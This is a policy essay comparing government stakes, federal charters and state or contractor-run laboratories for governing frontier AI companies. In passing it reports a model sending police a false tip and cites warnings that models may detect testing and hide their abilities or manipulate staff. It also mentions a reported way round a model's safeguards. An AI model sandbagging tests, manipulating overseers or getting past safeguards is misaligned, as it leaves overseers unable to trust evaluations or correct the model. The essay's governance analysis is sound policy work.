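Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Under the bill, each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to leave the Treasury holding half of the company. According to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100, halving each existing owner's portion. The company would also have to match any shares it issued later, including those it gave to staff.

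The tax would apply to companies that sell more than $200 million a year of AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic about $1.5 trillion in November, so half of their combined value would be about $1.2 trillion. Most of the fund would therefore have to come from other businesses, such as chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI arms of large technology companies.

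A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the fund's votes. The President would nominate its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also choose directors for the companies' boards, who could put the same goals ahead of the company's profits without being sued for it.

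In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published before the bill, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill instead requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. In a listed company with one class of shares, half the votes would probably be enough to fill every seat, because some of the other shareholders never vote.

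Anthropic's case would be more complicated. Because the tax applies to each class of shares separately, the company would apparently have to issue second copies of the share that elects most of its board and of the founders' controlling share. The state and the current holders could then block each other, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

Companies that combine AI with other work would have 90 days to separate the two, so Alphabet would have to part with Google DeepMind in that time. When Britain split its defence research agency, staff took about eight months to sort most of the records.

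The commission could also end up short of members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the President also nominates, has had only one of its five seats filled since October 2025. The bill does not specify who would vote the shares if most of the commission's seats were empty.

According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the general idea had support in the industry and on both sides of politics. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

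### What a director would learn

The bill gives the commission no inspectors, no power to demand documents and no right to hear about incidents. The bill's only new reporting duty would require large customers to tell the tax authorities which companies they buy AI from, so that the Treasury can find the companies that owe the tax.

The commission's directors would see board papers and could question managers, access that no American official can count on now. But directors usually know only what managers know and choose to tell them. Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. A government director there would have learned of it no sooner than the company did, and perhaps never, since the tip did no harm and a board has larger matters to discuss.

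The public would learn even less. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and, once a year, a report without confidential information on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. Another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards. Under a literal reading, the report would therefore be empty. This is presumably a drafting error that Congress could easily fix.

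QinetiQ's history gives little reason to expect that owning shares in a company will help a government discover poor work. The Ministry of Defence owned 62.5% of QinetiQ in 2004, when the company approved the safety work on the Nimrod aircraft without reading the reports. The ministry's golden share let it veto contracts and owners that threatened defence interests, but a veto does not help an owner that is unaware of a problem.

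In Hart and colleagues' model, a manager who needs the government's consent cuts fewer corners than one who can act alone. Half the votes would give the commission something like that power over decisions that reach the board. Boards vote on large matters, such as building a new data centre, and sometimes on whether to release a model, but they rarely discuss routine matters, such as whether a team should check the records of last week's tests.

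### Five per cent for everyone

President Trump took up a milder version of the idea. On 5 June he told reporters that government stakes in AI companies would make the public partners in the technology and "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Supporters in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind.

Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his plan. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted every leading American developer to give 5% of its shares to a common fund. The proposal is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware valued 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion.

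The same share of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion at November's price. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders's would, these two stakes would bring each American about $17 a year. Sanders's office promises more than $1,000. A small stake in a few AI companies would not make anyone rich unless the companies' value rose many times over.

The talks were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal might need an act of Congress. The AI sovereign wealth fund was still only an idea in late August, when Zuckerman discussed it in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026).

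Trump's government has already bought into more than a dozen companies in other industries, by the American Action Forum's count. The best known is the chipmaker Intel, where it took a stake of about 10% in August 2025. The shares had risen about fourfold by the time NOTUS published *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The stake was never meant to give officials a view of how Intel works. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the company's board on most matters.

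A stake in an AI company on the same terms as the government's stake in Intel would give the state less than an ordinary shareholder gets. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are registered, shareholders with a proper reason can ask for certain company records, such as board minutes. A 5% stake would also be large enough for the state to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting the public benefit. That power would be useful but would probably bring information only after something had gone wrong.

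### Canada's stake in Cohere

On 29 October 2026, the Canadian government committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models for businesses and governments. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere is worth $36 billion, so the government's stake would be below 5%. The government will pay in stages and report regularly on whether the company keeps its promises.

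Cohere's promises, set out in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), are mostly economic. Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing there, and keep its headquarters in the country. It must also "keep working" with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, as it already does. The announcement does not mention a right to test models or a duty to report accidents.

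Days after Canada's stake in Cohere was announced, venture capitalists were still asking what control the deal gave the government, according to *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said this will not be the last such investment.

| Plan | Shares | Votes and board seats | New safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of every class, paid as a tax | Half the votes, and as many directors as they can elect | Whatever its directors learn |
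| Altman's reported idea | 5% of each leading developer, as a contribution | None reported | None reported |
| Intel, 2025 | About 10% | Votes with the board on most matters, no seat | None |
| Cohere, 2026 | Under 5%, for up to C$1.6 billion | Unclear | None beyond existing work with the safety institute |

### An inspector with money at stake

*Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) quotes Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, an economic policy campaign group, who described Ottawa as becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. Canada was in a similar position in 2008, when its government dismissed the nuclear regulator's president over the Chalk River reactor.

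American officials could face the same conflict. Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The government, which owned no shares in the company, had already delayed one of its models, GPT-5.6, days before Altman's proposal became public, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Treasury already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, so it has an interest in OpenAI's success whether or not it owns 5% of the company. But taxes go into general revenue, whereas shares in individual citizens' accounts would let millions of people see what a delayed model had cost them. Axios reported that one option was to put the shares in "Trump accounts", the government's new investment accounts for children.

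The Sanders bill would create a stronger pressure of this kind. A yearly payout of 5% on $7 trillion is $350 billion. The bill would bar payouts from forcing the sale of shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends unless the commission chose to sell some shares. Zuckerman notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to make a profit. A commission with household payments to fund would want them to become profitable quickly, and slower, more careful releases would not help.

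Evidence is mixed on whether governments regulate the organizations they own less strictly. American regulators were less likely to fine government-owned power plants and hospitals for breaking air pollution law than private ones. But Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation served the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) with an improvement notice after the Ministry of Defence had taken the company over. The difference may be that the regulator does not benefit from AWE's success or report to the ministry. Norway has a similar arrangement for oil, where the state owns about two-thirds of the energy company Equinor and a separate safety authority inspects its platforms.

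Government ownership would therefore do less harm to inspection if one part of government held the shares and another did the inspecting. The Sanders bill takes a step in this direction by putting the fund under an independent commission, but it does not create an inspector.

Private shareholders' interests could also conflict with national security, as they did when the privatised uranium company USEC lost money on fuel from Russian warheads. USEC's directors had to satisfy shareholders, and the state had no votes. Under the Sanders bill, the state's directors could lawfully accept a loss for the sake of public safety. That would have helped with USEC, but it would not end the conflict, because private investors would still own half of each company and could refuse to put in more money. National security is also not among the commission's five goals, although one of its seven members is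 to represent "public safety or national security interests". If the Pentagon wanted a company to lift its limits on military use, the commission would have to decide for itself which choice better served public safety.

### One owner in every boardroom

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that government shareholders would choose winners, and that suppliers would compete for the White House's favour instead of offering the best product. Private directors might also change their votes for fear of retaliation, which is easier to believe after the government's treatment of Anthropic. Sanders could reply that his commissioners would serve fixed terms, come from both parties and publish their votes. Nothing in Altman's idea would restrain a president as much as those rules would restrain a commission.

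David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposes the Sanders bill. According to Ma (2026), Sacks accepts that the idea appeals even to conservatives and blames the chief executives of AI companies for its appeal.

The Forum's most technical objection is about competition. American law generally forbids one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The commission would put directors with identical instructions on the boards of all the competing companies. The bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate how the companies compete, but the Forum doubts anyone could enforce this when every government director has the same goals.

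The ban on coordinating competitive conduct causes a worse problem for the bill's supporters, because the commission would very likely break it by voting to delay new models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down", and Anthropic has told investors that it would accept most measures to slow development only if the whole industry did. The commission would have half the votes at every company, but it could lawfully slow down only one, which would mostly help the others. Congress would have to add a safety exception to the bill before the shares could serve Sanders's purpose.

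Zuckerman objects from the opposite direction that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition, and that the companies may want it for that reason. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company, but Congress could still use other money. After USEC was privatized, the government kept finding ways to support it because it still needed the company's work.

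### Sharing wealth and preventing accidents

Most arguments for these plans are about money. Sanders argues that AI companies owe the public a share because they built their models on everyone's books, art and computer code. Altman and Trump talk about giving ordinary people part of the gains. These are serious arguments, but they don't depend on AI being dangerous.

The state could share in the gains from AI without voting power by holding non-voting shares, like those that Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, or by taxing profits. Alaska's fund is funded by oil revenue and does not need seats on the boards of oil companies. Norway's oil fund, worth over $2 trillion, invests in thousands of companies worldwide so that the country depends less on oil. A fund that held only AI shares would make the country depend more on AI, and the households it paid would have a reason to resent any safety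 rule that lowered the share price.

Officials can also inspect a company without owning any of it. The European Commission, for example, can now demand documents from AI developers and test their models. Voting shares would also give officials a say in decisions that no rule covers, such as how fast to expand. The value of that say depends on who casts the votes and how much they know.

### What a charter could require

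Unlike a shareholding, a public charter attaches duties to the company itself. American companies already get a charter from a state, usually Delaware, but it imposes few duties. Congress could require the largest AI developers to hold a federal charter as well. In return for the right to operate, a developer might have to admit inspectors, report incidents and ask permission before transferring a model's weights abroad.

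National banks already operate under federal charters. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, issues the charters, regularly examines the banks on site, and can close a bank that fails. Most of the safety benefit comes from these examinations.

Public directors are a weaker safeguard. Fannie Mae, a mortgage company owned by private shareholders, had a charter from Congress with a public purpose, and for years the President could appoint five of its 18 directors. In September 2008 the government had to take control of it. A mortgage company is a poor guide to AI accidents, but Fannie Mae shows that risks can build up even with public directors on the board.

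Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018, would have required every American company with revenue above $1 billion to get a federal charter. Directors would have had to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would have elected at least 40% of them. A state attorney general could have asked a new federal office to revoke the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law. The company would then have had a year to persuade Congress to let it keep the charter. The bill never passed, and it provided for no safety inspectors because it was not about AI or accidents.

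Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, applied the idea to AI in June 2026. His campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), would make every frontier developer a public benefit corporation with a duty to put safety before profit. Anthropic and OpenAI already have that legal form, so this requirement would mainly affect Google DeepMind and xAI. It would also stop shareholders from voting to give up the status, as xAI did. The public would appoint or elect a majority of each board, half the seats plus one, but the plan does not explain who would make the appointments or who could withdraw a charter.

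El-Sayed's plan also supports Sanders's 50% stake, but adds a duty to report harm and a federal agency to test models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. It therefore does not rely on directors to find problems, which makes it the better plan for safety, though it is a campaign document and omits most of the details.

A regulator may be unwilling to withdraw a charter because the penalty is so drastic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could hardly close USEC when it was the only domestic supplier of enriched uranium. The threat of withdrawal would be more believable against one of several AI developers, but a company that lost its charter would still have its model weights, and its customers would still depend on them. The federal government could replace the operator at Los Alamos because it owned the site. A charter for an AI company would have to specify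 in advance who would take over the weights and the staff if the charter were withdrawn.

The government could also use the power to withdraw a charter to put pressure on a company for other reasons. If Anthropic's right to exist had depended on a federal office in early 2026, the Pentagon would have had more leverage in its dispute over autonomous warfare and surveillance. Warren's conditions, which require repeated lawbreaking and allow a year's delay, would make such pressure harder. But they would also keep the office from acting in time against a company that had broken no law but was about to release a dangerous model.

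## AI laboratories run by the state or by its contractors

Some proposals would put the state in charge of AI work, either directly or through a contractor, as at Los Alamos. Shares, board seats and charters would all leave an AI company in charge of its own work. The proposals for state control have different aims, including public access to AI, less power for billionaires, an advantage over China and a way to stop a dangerous experiment.

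### Who wants a state laboratory

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue that investors may never get their money back, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. They propose that if the companies fail, the government should take them over and split each in two. National laboratories on civil service pay would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Anthropic's share sale in November suggests that investors have not rejected it yet.

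The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should take over the AI companies now and pay their owners nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other customers. The act may be too weak for this. Ackerman conceded in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* that it is "a messy law", and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that it mostly just gives the government this priority. Belfield expects strong legal and political opposition to any seizure without payment, while buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions.

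A third group wants a single government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. In Situational Awareness' *The Project* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted such a project by 2027 or 2028. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

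Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project is wise, but sets out seven features that would make it safer:

- rules for passing warnings up to the leadership
- procedures for pausing work
- a board with binding powers
- separate audit and risk teams
- a group that plans for crises with other countries
- research on verifying treaties
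- limits on research done by AI itself

The pause procedure borrows from Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision.

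Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, based on the F-35 fighter program. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 with contractors from several allied countries, and the program ran late and over budget. The partners would buy chips together, train one model as a pilot project, and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. The United States would make the final decisions, though allies and companies could withdraw. Belfield ranks this plan above both private and purely national projects on five of seven tests, including safety, but last on feasibility.

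Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case and none of them checked it properly, which gives some reason to doubt Belfield's view that involving several decision-makers would make the project safer.

Smaller plans would leave private developers alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded centre that could compete with industry for staff and advise the Commerce Department. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, uses the department's 17 national laboratories to build an AI platform for science. According to the Hamiltonian Journal, the mission has no way to draw on private companies' ability to work at scale.

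For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States did so by 2035. A consortium of laboratories accounted for 14 points of this, a single private contractor for 9, a government laboratory and a nationalised company for 4 each, and legal compulsion for 3. The average uncertainty range was 11% to 61%, so the ranking is more informative than the total. The participants thought the government would prefer less coercive arrangements that drew on private talent, which is how it has staffed Los Alamos since 1943.

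### Control without ownership

In 2024, AI governance researchers introduced the term "soft nationalisation" for a government gradually taking control of AI companies without buying them. They expected officials to combine many tools, such as reporting duties, security rules and limits on customers, and to take over a company only as a last resort.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, argues that nationalization is already happening. It describes three stages in which officials first get to see the companies' work, then gain a say over training and release, and finally bring the models into secure government systems. A US executive order that month rejected licensing but created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release.

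The government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way round the safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, and Anthropic said the problem was limited. In the Cairo Review's view, the companies and several agencies improvised the decision because nobody had settled who had the authority to make it.

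State involvement in AI has kept growing. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

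China has less need to seize its companies. It can already steer them through registration rules, state purchasing and the supply of computing power, and a takeover might drive away their best researchers.

Soft nationalisation gives the state power over a model without making it answerable for the results. Whether officials delay a release or allow it, the company still owns the model and faces the lawsuits if harm follows. Officials at the nuclear weapons laboratories gained control in a similar way, by insisting on more and more approvals.

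### A contractor-run AI laboratory with an award fee

Suppose the Energy Department built a data centre and hired an AI company to run it under a GOCO contract. The department would own the computers and the model weights, reimburse the company's costs, and pay it a fee of up to $100 million a year based on its performance marks. The $100 million is invented, but the shares below are Triad's 2025 marks at Los Alamos.

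| Goal at Los Alamos | Share of fee | What officials could count at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 35% | Models delivered on time, scores on military tasks |
| Global nuclear security | 10% | Tools for detecting cyberattacks or secret training |
| Science and technology | 10% | Research results, scores on scientific tests |
| Safety, security and business operations | 15% | Incidents reported, safety documents filed |
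| Construction and infrastructure | 15% | New computing capacity |
| Leadership | 15% | Little, so officials would use their judgement |

Suppose managers can meet a delivery date by cutting three weeks of safety tests. Delivering on time raises the company's mark for the first goal from 80% to 95%, which is worth $5.25 million. If officials notice the missing tests and lower the safety mark from 85% to 60%, the company loses $3.75 million but is still $1.5 million better off. If nobody notices, it gains the full $5.25 million.

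Tying a larger share of the operator's fee to safety would give it more reason to prevent safety problems, but also more reason to underreport them. A flat fee, like the University of California's, would do little to make an inattentive operator more careful.

The fee might not matter much to the company. Anthropic takes in $100 million from its customers in about thirteen hours. A company with that much revenue might send its second-best people to the government's laboratory, as a former director of Los Alamos thought Bechtel and its partners had done.

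#### The hazards that would escape the marks

The most dangerous faults would do no visible damage during the year. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise when people are testing it and hide its abilities, so a good test result proves little. A laboratory could also have too few people to design the tests or read the records. Yearly ratings did not prevent a similar shortage at Los Alamos before the plutonium stoppage of 2013.

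#### Who would write the safety case

The people who train the model know it best, so the contractor's technical teams would have to write the safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that they present one to the board before training begins, before staff use the model in their own work, and whenever the model gains access to new systems or data. Two-thirds of the board, or a similar supermajority, would have to agree before work continued.

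The Nimrod crash showed that a safety case does little good if nobody reads it properly. An AI laboratory would need reviewers with enough time and skill to reject a bad safety case, and a named official accountable for each one accepted.

A state AI project might also have to accept long delays. American rules expect a reactor to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, which gives its designer a number to work towards. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a figure for an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that full safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Los Alamos, by contrast, kept working for years with criticality evaluations that it knew were poor. The contract should therefore let the operator keep its full fee during a pause for safety.

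#### Who would inspect it

If Congress modeled oversight of a government AI project on that of the nuclear weapons laboratories, the Energy Department would inspect its own project and an outside board would advise it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding powers, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its members would be chosen much as the president and Senate choose those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

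The difference between a board that advises and one that must approve the work would matter most when seats were empty. Work at the weapons sites continues although the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has only one member. At an AI project that needed the board's approval for each step, empty seats would stop the work. That is the safer default, but it would put great pressure on Congress to bypass the board, as Canada's parliament bypassed its nuclear regulator over the Chalk River reactor.

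Inspectors would also rely on staff willing to talk. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The law would also have to prevent orders like the Department of Energy's in 2018, which restricted contact with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

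#### Who would pay for damage

The Price-Anderson Act covers only nuclear accidents, so an AI contractor would ask for a separate indemnity. If Congress granted one on the same terms, the company would risk little more than its fee, whereas a private developer today can lose everything it owns in court. Victims' compensation would not depend on the company staying solvent, but they might wait decades for it, as the landowners near Rocky Flats did. They could also be anywhere in the world and might struggle to show which model had harmed them.

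### Where the comparison is weak

Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied by anyone who obtains them, and closing the laboratory would not bring the copies back. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. The risk of theft is one of the better arguments for state control, because governments have long experience of guarding secrets.

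The contract would also have to settle who owned the weights. Sandia's arrangements for ordinary research would be unsuitable. According to a notice in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the Sandia employee who wrote the paper owns it, and the government has a permanent licence.

Los Alamos has one main customer, whereas AI companies together serve more than a billion people. The government could pause plutonium work there for four years without closing anyone's business. If it paused the only AI laboratory, existing models could stay in use, but the government would have to run and repair them and decide who could use them.

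Anthropic's commitments for future computing alone equal about four times the entire annual federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

These laboratories could lose staff, because AI researchers can join a rival or start a company, whereas warhead designers have few other employers. Belfield expects strict security, including windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones, intrusive vetting and rules against foreign staff, to make it harder to keep people. Civil service pay would not help. The government could stop its staff leaving for American rivals by monopolising advanced chips. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Defense Production Act might allow this, but lawyers are divided on the question.

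AI methods also change within months. If an AI laboratory took five years to produce an acceptable safety case, as AWE did for its uranium building, nobody would still be using the model it had assessed. Even if the state set a contractor's award fee every year, it would often be judging the previous year's technology.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies built the telephone networks and the state regulated them later. AI has so far developed as the telephone networks did, so the government would have to take over or outbid existing laboratories, which it never had to do with nuclear weapons.

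### Where the comparison holds

A state AI project would be at least as secretive as a weapons laboratory. Belfield notes that the Manhattan Project hid its spending from the vice-president and Congress. Secrecy later contributed to false American fears of falling behind the Soviet Union in bombers and missiles. Inside a secret laboratory, few people can challenge a mistaken belief about a rival. The DNFSB has had trouble publishing its weekly reports, which suggests that outsiders would learn little about an AI project's accidents.

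Hazards are hard to see at both nuclear and AI laboratories. A visitor could not tell whether the plutonium limits posted at Los Alamos were correct, or whether a model in a data centre was hiding its abilities. In both places, the operator's own staff would probably be the first to notice a problem.

The state also knows less than the operator. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Alternative to Regulation* that a government that builds AI gains practical knowledge it cannot get by regulating from outside. That is plausible if civil servants do the building, but under a contract the operator's staff gain the knowledge, as Britain's Ministry of Defence found with AWE. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that the project might hire most of the experts qualified to oversee it.

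### Innovation and concentrated power

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both full nationalisation and partial government stakes. Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical methods to support, that competition and innovation would suffer, and that broad taxes and general regulations could deal with the risks instead.

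Schneier and Sanders reply that much of the competition is wasteful because rival companies spend fortunes training similar models. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the stronger argument that companies racing each other have a reason to weaken their own safety rules, while a single project could set one limit and keep to it. State ownership also doesn't have to mean a single team. The United States has had two weapons-design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952.

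Others fear what a government would do with the only advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the one ring* also argues against a single project, but acknowledges that high safety standards might be harder to maintain across many separate projects. The forecasters gave a 46% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project.

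Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a national project with today's lightly regulated industry. They think a national project would reduce misuse by terrorists and criminals but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, because a government racing China would cut corners just as companies do.

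Supporters of a central project can answer that a few companies already hold a great deal of power. Belfield also suggests limiting the project to training the basic model and supplying it to licensed organisations in each country, much as a uranium enrichment plant supplies many power stations. Those organisations would adapt the model and sell access, and an inspectorate would watch for diversion. This would spread the benefits, but the state would still decide who got a licence.

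The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would not solve the problem either, because it would rule only on whether a model was technically safe and leave decisions about its strategic uses to the government. It would have had almost nothing to decide in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

### Regulation without ownership

Belfield describes how regulators could gain most of the same safeguards while the companies stayed private. A developer would notify the government before a large training run and submit a safety case. Auditors would check the biggest data centres for secret training, and regulators could block the release of a dangerous model. A company that refused to cooperate would be barred from buying the advanced chips it needed. Britain's nuclear regulator already has similar powers over AWE, and used them before and after the ministry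 took the company back.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that one blueprint for federal regulation depends on tests and audit methods that do not exist yet. This is a serious problem for a regulator, but a state laboratory would have it too. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project develop better tests as one of its first tasks and set cautious limits in the meantime. A regulator could do the same.

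Regulation could end the race between American companies if it set the same limit for all of them. A national laboratory would have an advantage over regulation if officials needed to direct the research themselves, or if the companies could not protect their model weights from foreign spies. Neither approach would bind Chinese developers. Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favors a project run jointly by several countries.
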